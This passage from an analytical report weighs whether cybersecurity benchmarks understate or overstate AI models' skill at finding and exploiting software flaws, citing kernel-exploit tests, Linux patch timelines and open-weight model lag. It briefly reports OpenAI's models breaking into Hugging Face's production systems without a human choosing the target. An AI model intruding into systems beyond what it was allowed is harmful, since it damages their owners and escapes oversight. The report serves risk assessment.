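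A more serious problem is that the tests don't cover a complete attack. Anthropic acknowledges that its patch study left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. An attacker would need an account or another exploit to use any of the 948 Linux vulnerabilities, and would still have to get past the browser's outer defences after using the Firefox exploits.

No one defends the target during the tests, either. A model in a virtual machine can crash the kernel repeatedly and start again, but repeated crashes on a company's server might prompt someone to investigate. Irregular's evasion results suggest that the lack of defenders matters, as does its finding that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Even so, Irregular concluded that misuse of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because the model could consistently find and exploit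 serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against the view that models can exploit software only in benchmarks. OpenAI's models reached a real company's production systems without anyone choosing the target for them. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks would succeed, and Hugging Face did detect this one. But it shows that models can sometimes connect the steps that exploitation benchmarks test separately or leave out.

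### Why they may understate it

A benchmark has to limit how much each attempt costs, whereas a determined attacker can spend more on a valuable target. Mythos Preview's results on the Linux kernel suggest how much difference extra spending could make. In ExploitGym, it exploited 12 of 193 kernel flaws (6%) in two hours each, with the defences off. In an earlier Anthropic test, it selected the 40 most promising of 100 kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. That is at least 21% of the original 100. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

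The two sets of flaws were different, so the extra time may not explain the whole gap. Letting the model choose its targets did not raise the 21%, because the flaws it rejected still count as failures in that figure. But it did keep the model from spending its budget on hopeless cases, which a real attacker would also try to avoid.

Field experience also suggests that benchmarks miss useful skills. Trail of Bits, a security company that works with OpenAI, asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for a particular class of flaw in zlib, a widely used data compression library. The company's *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that the model set up fuzzing across a dozen entry points in one day, and that this would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The model produced several findings that the company was reporting privately. CyberGym supplies an entry point for every task,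 so its scores don't reflect a model's ability to build one.

Better harnesses can also raise a model's results after the developer has published its score. Microsoft's MDASH, for example, beat the top CyberGym entry using only generally available models. A government that assessed those models individually would have underestimated what a well-funded group could do with them.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different abilities. The evidence that benchmarks understate models is about finding flaws and writing exploits, where real projects with large budgets have produced more than the scores suggested. The sceptical evidence is about whole intrusions against defended targets, which the benchmarks hardly measure. A software maker deciding how quickly to release patches should therefore assume that the scores are too low, but a bank can learn little from them about whether a model could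 get through its network undetected.

### How long a restriction can last

Restricting access to a model keeps its abilities from most attackers only until an unrestricted model has the same abilities. Open-weight models matter most here because people can download them, and the developer then cannot withdraw those copies or reliably enforce safeguards on them. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from several cybersecurity benchmarks, the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

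If that lag applied to exploit writing, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview's April results by about October or November 2026. But the lag is an average across benchmarks and may not apply to this skill. Nearly saturated tests make models look closer than they are, and in May the gap on the harder tests was very wide. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, exploited four of ExploitGym's 898 vulnerabilities, while Mythos Preview exploited 157. All the closed models in that test dated from 2026, so its results do not show how GLM-5.1 compared with closed models from six or seven months earlier.

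The lag also determines how much time defenders have to repair what the restricted models find. Radar Digital reports that by the end of OpenAI's ten-day Linux run and analysis, developers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities. Another 43 patches were in preparation. Some of those fixes came from the Linux community's own work, and OpenAI had reported the most serious flaws first. At the same pace, developers would need about five months to fix all 948, and users would still have to install the updates.
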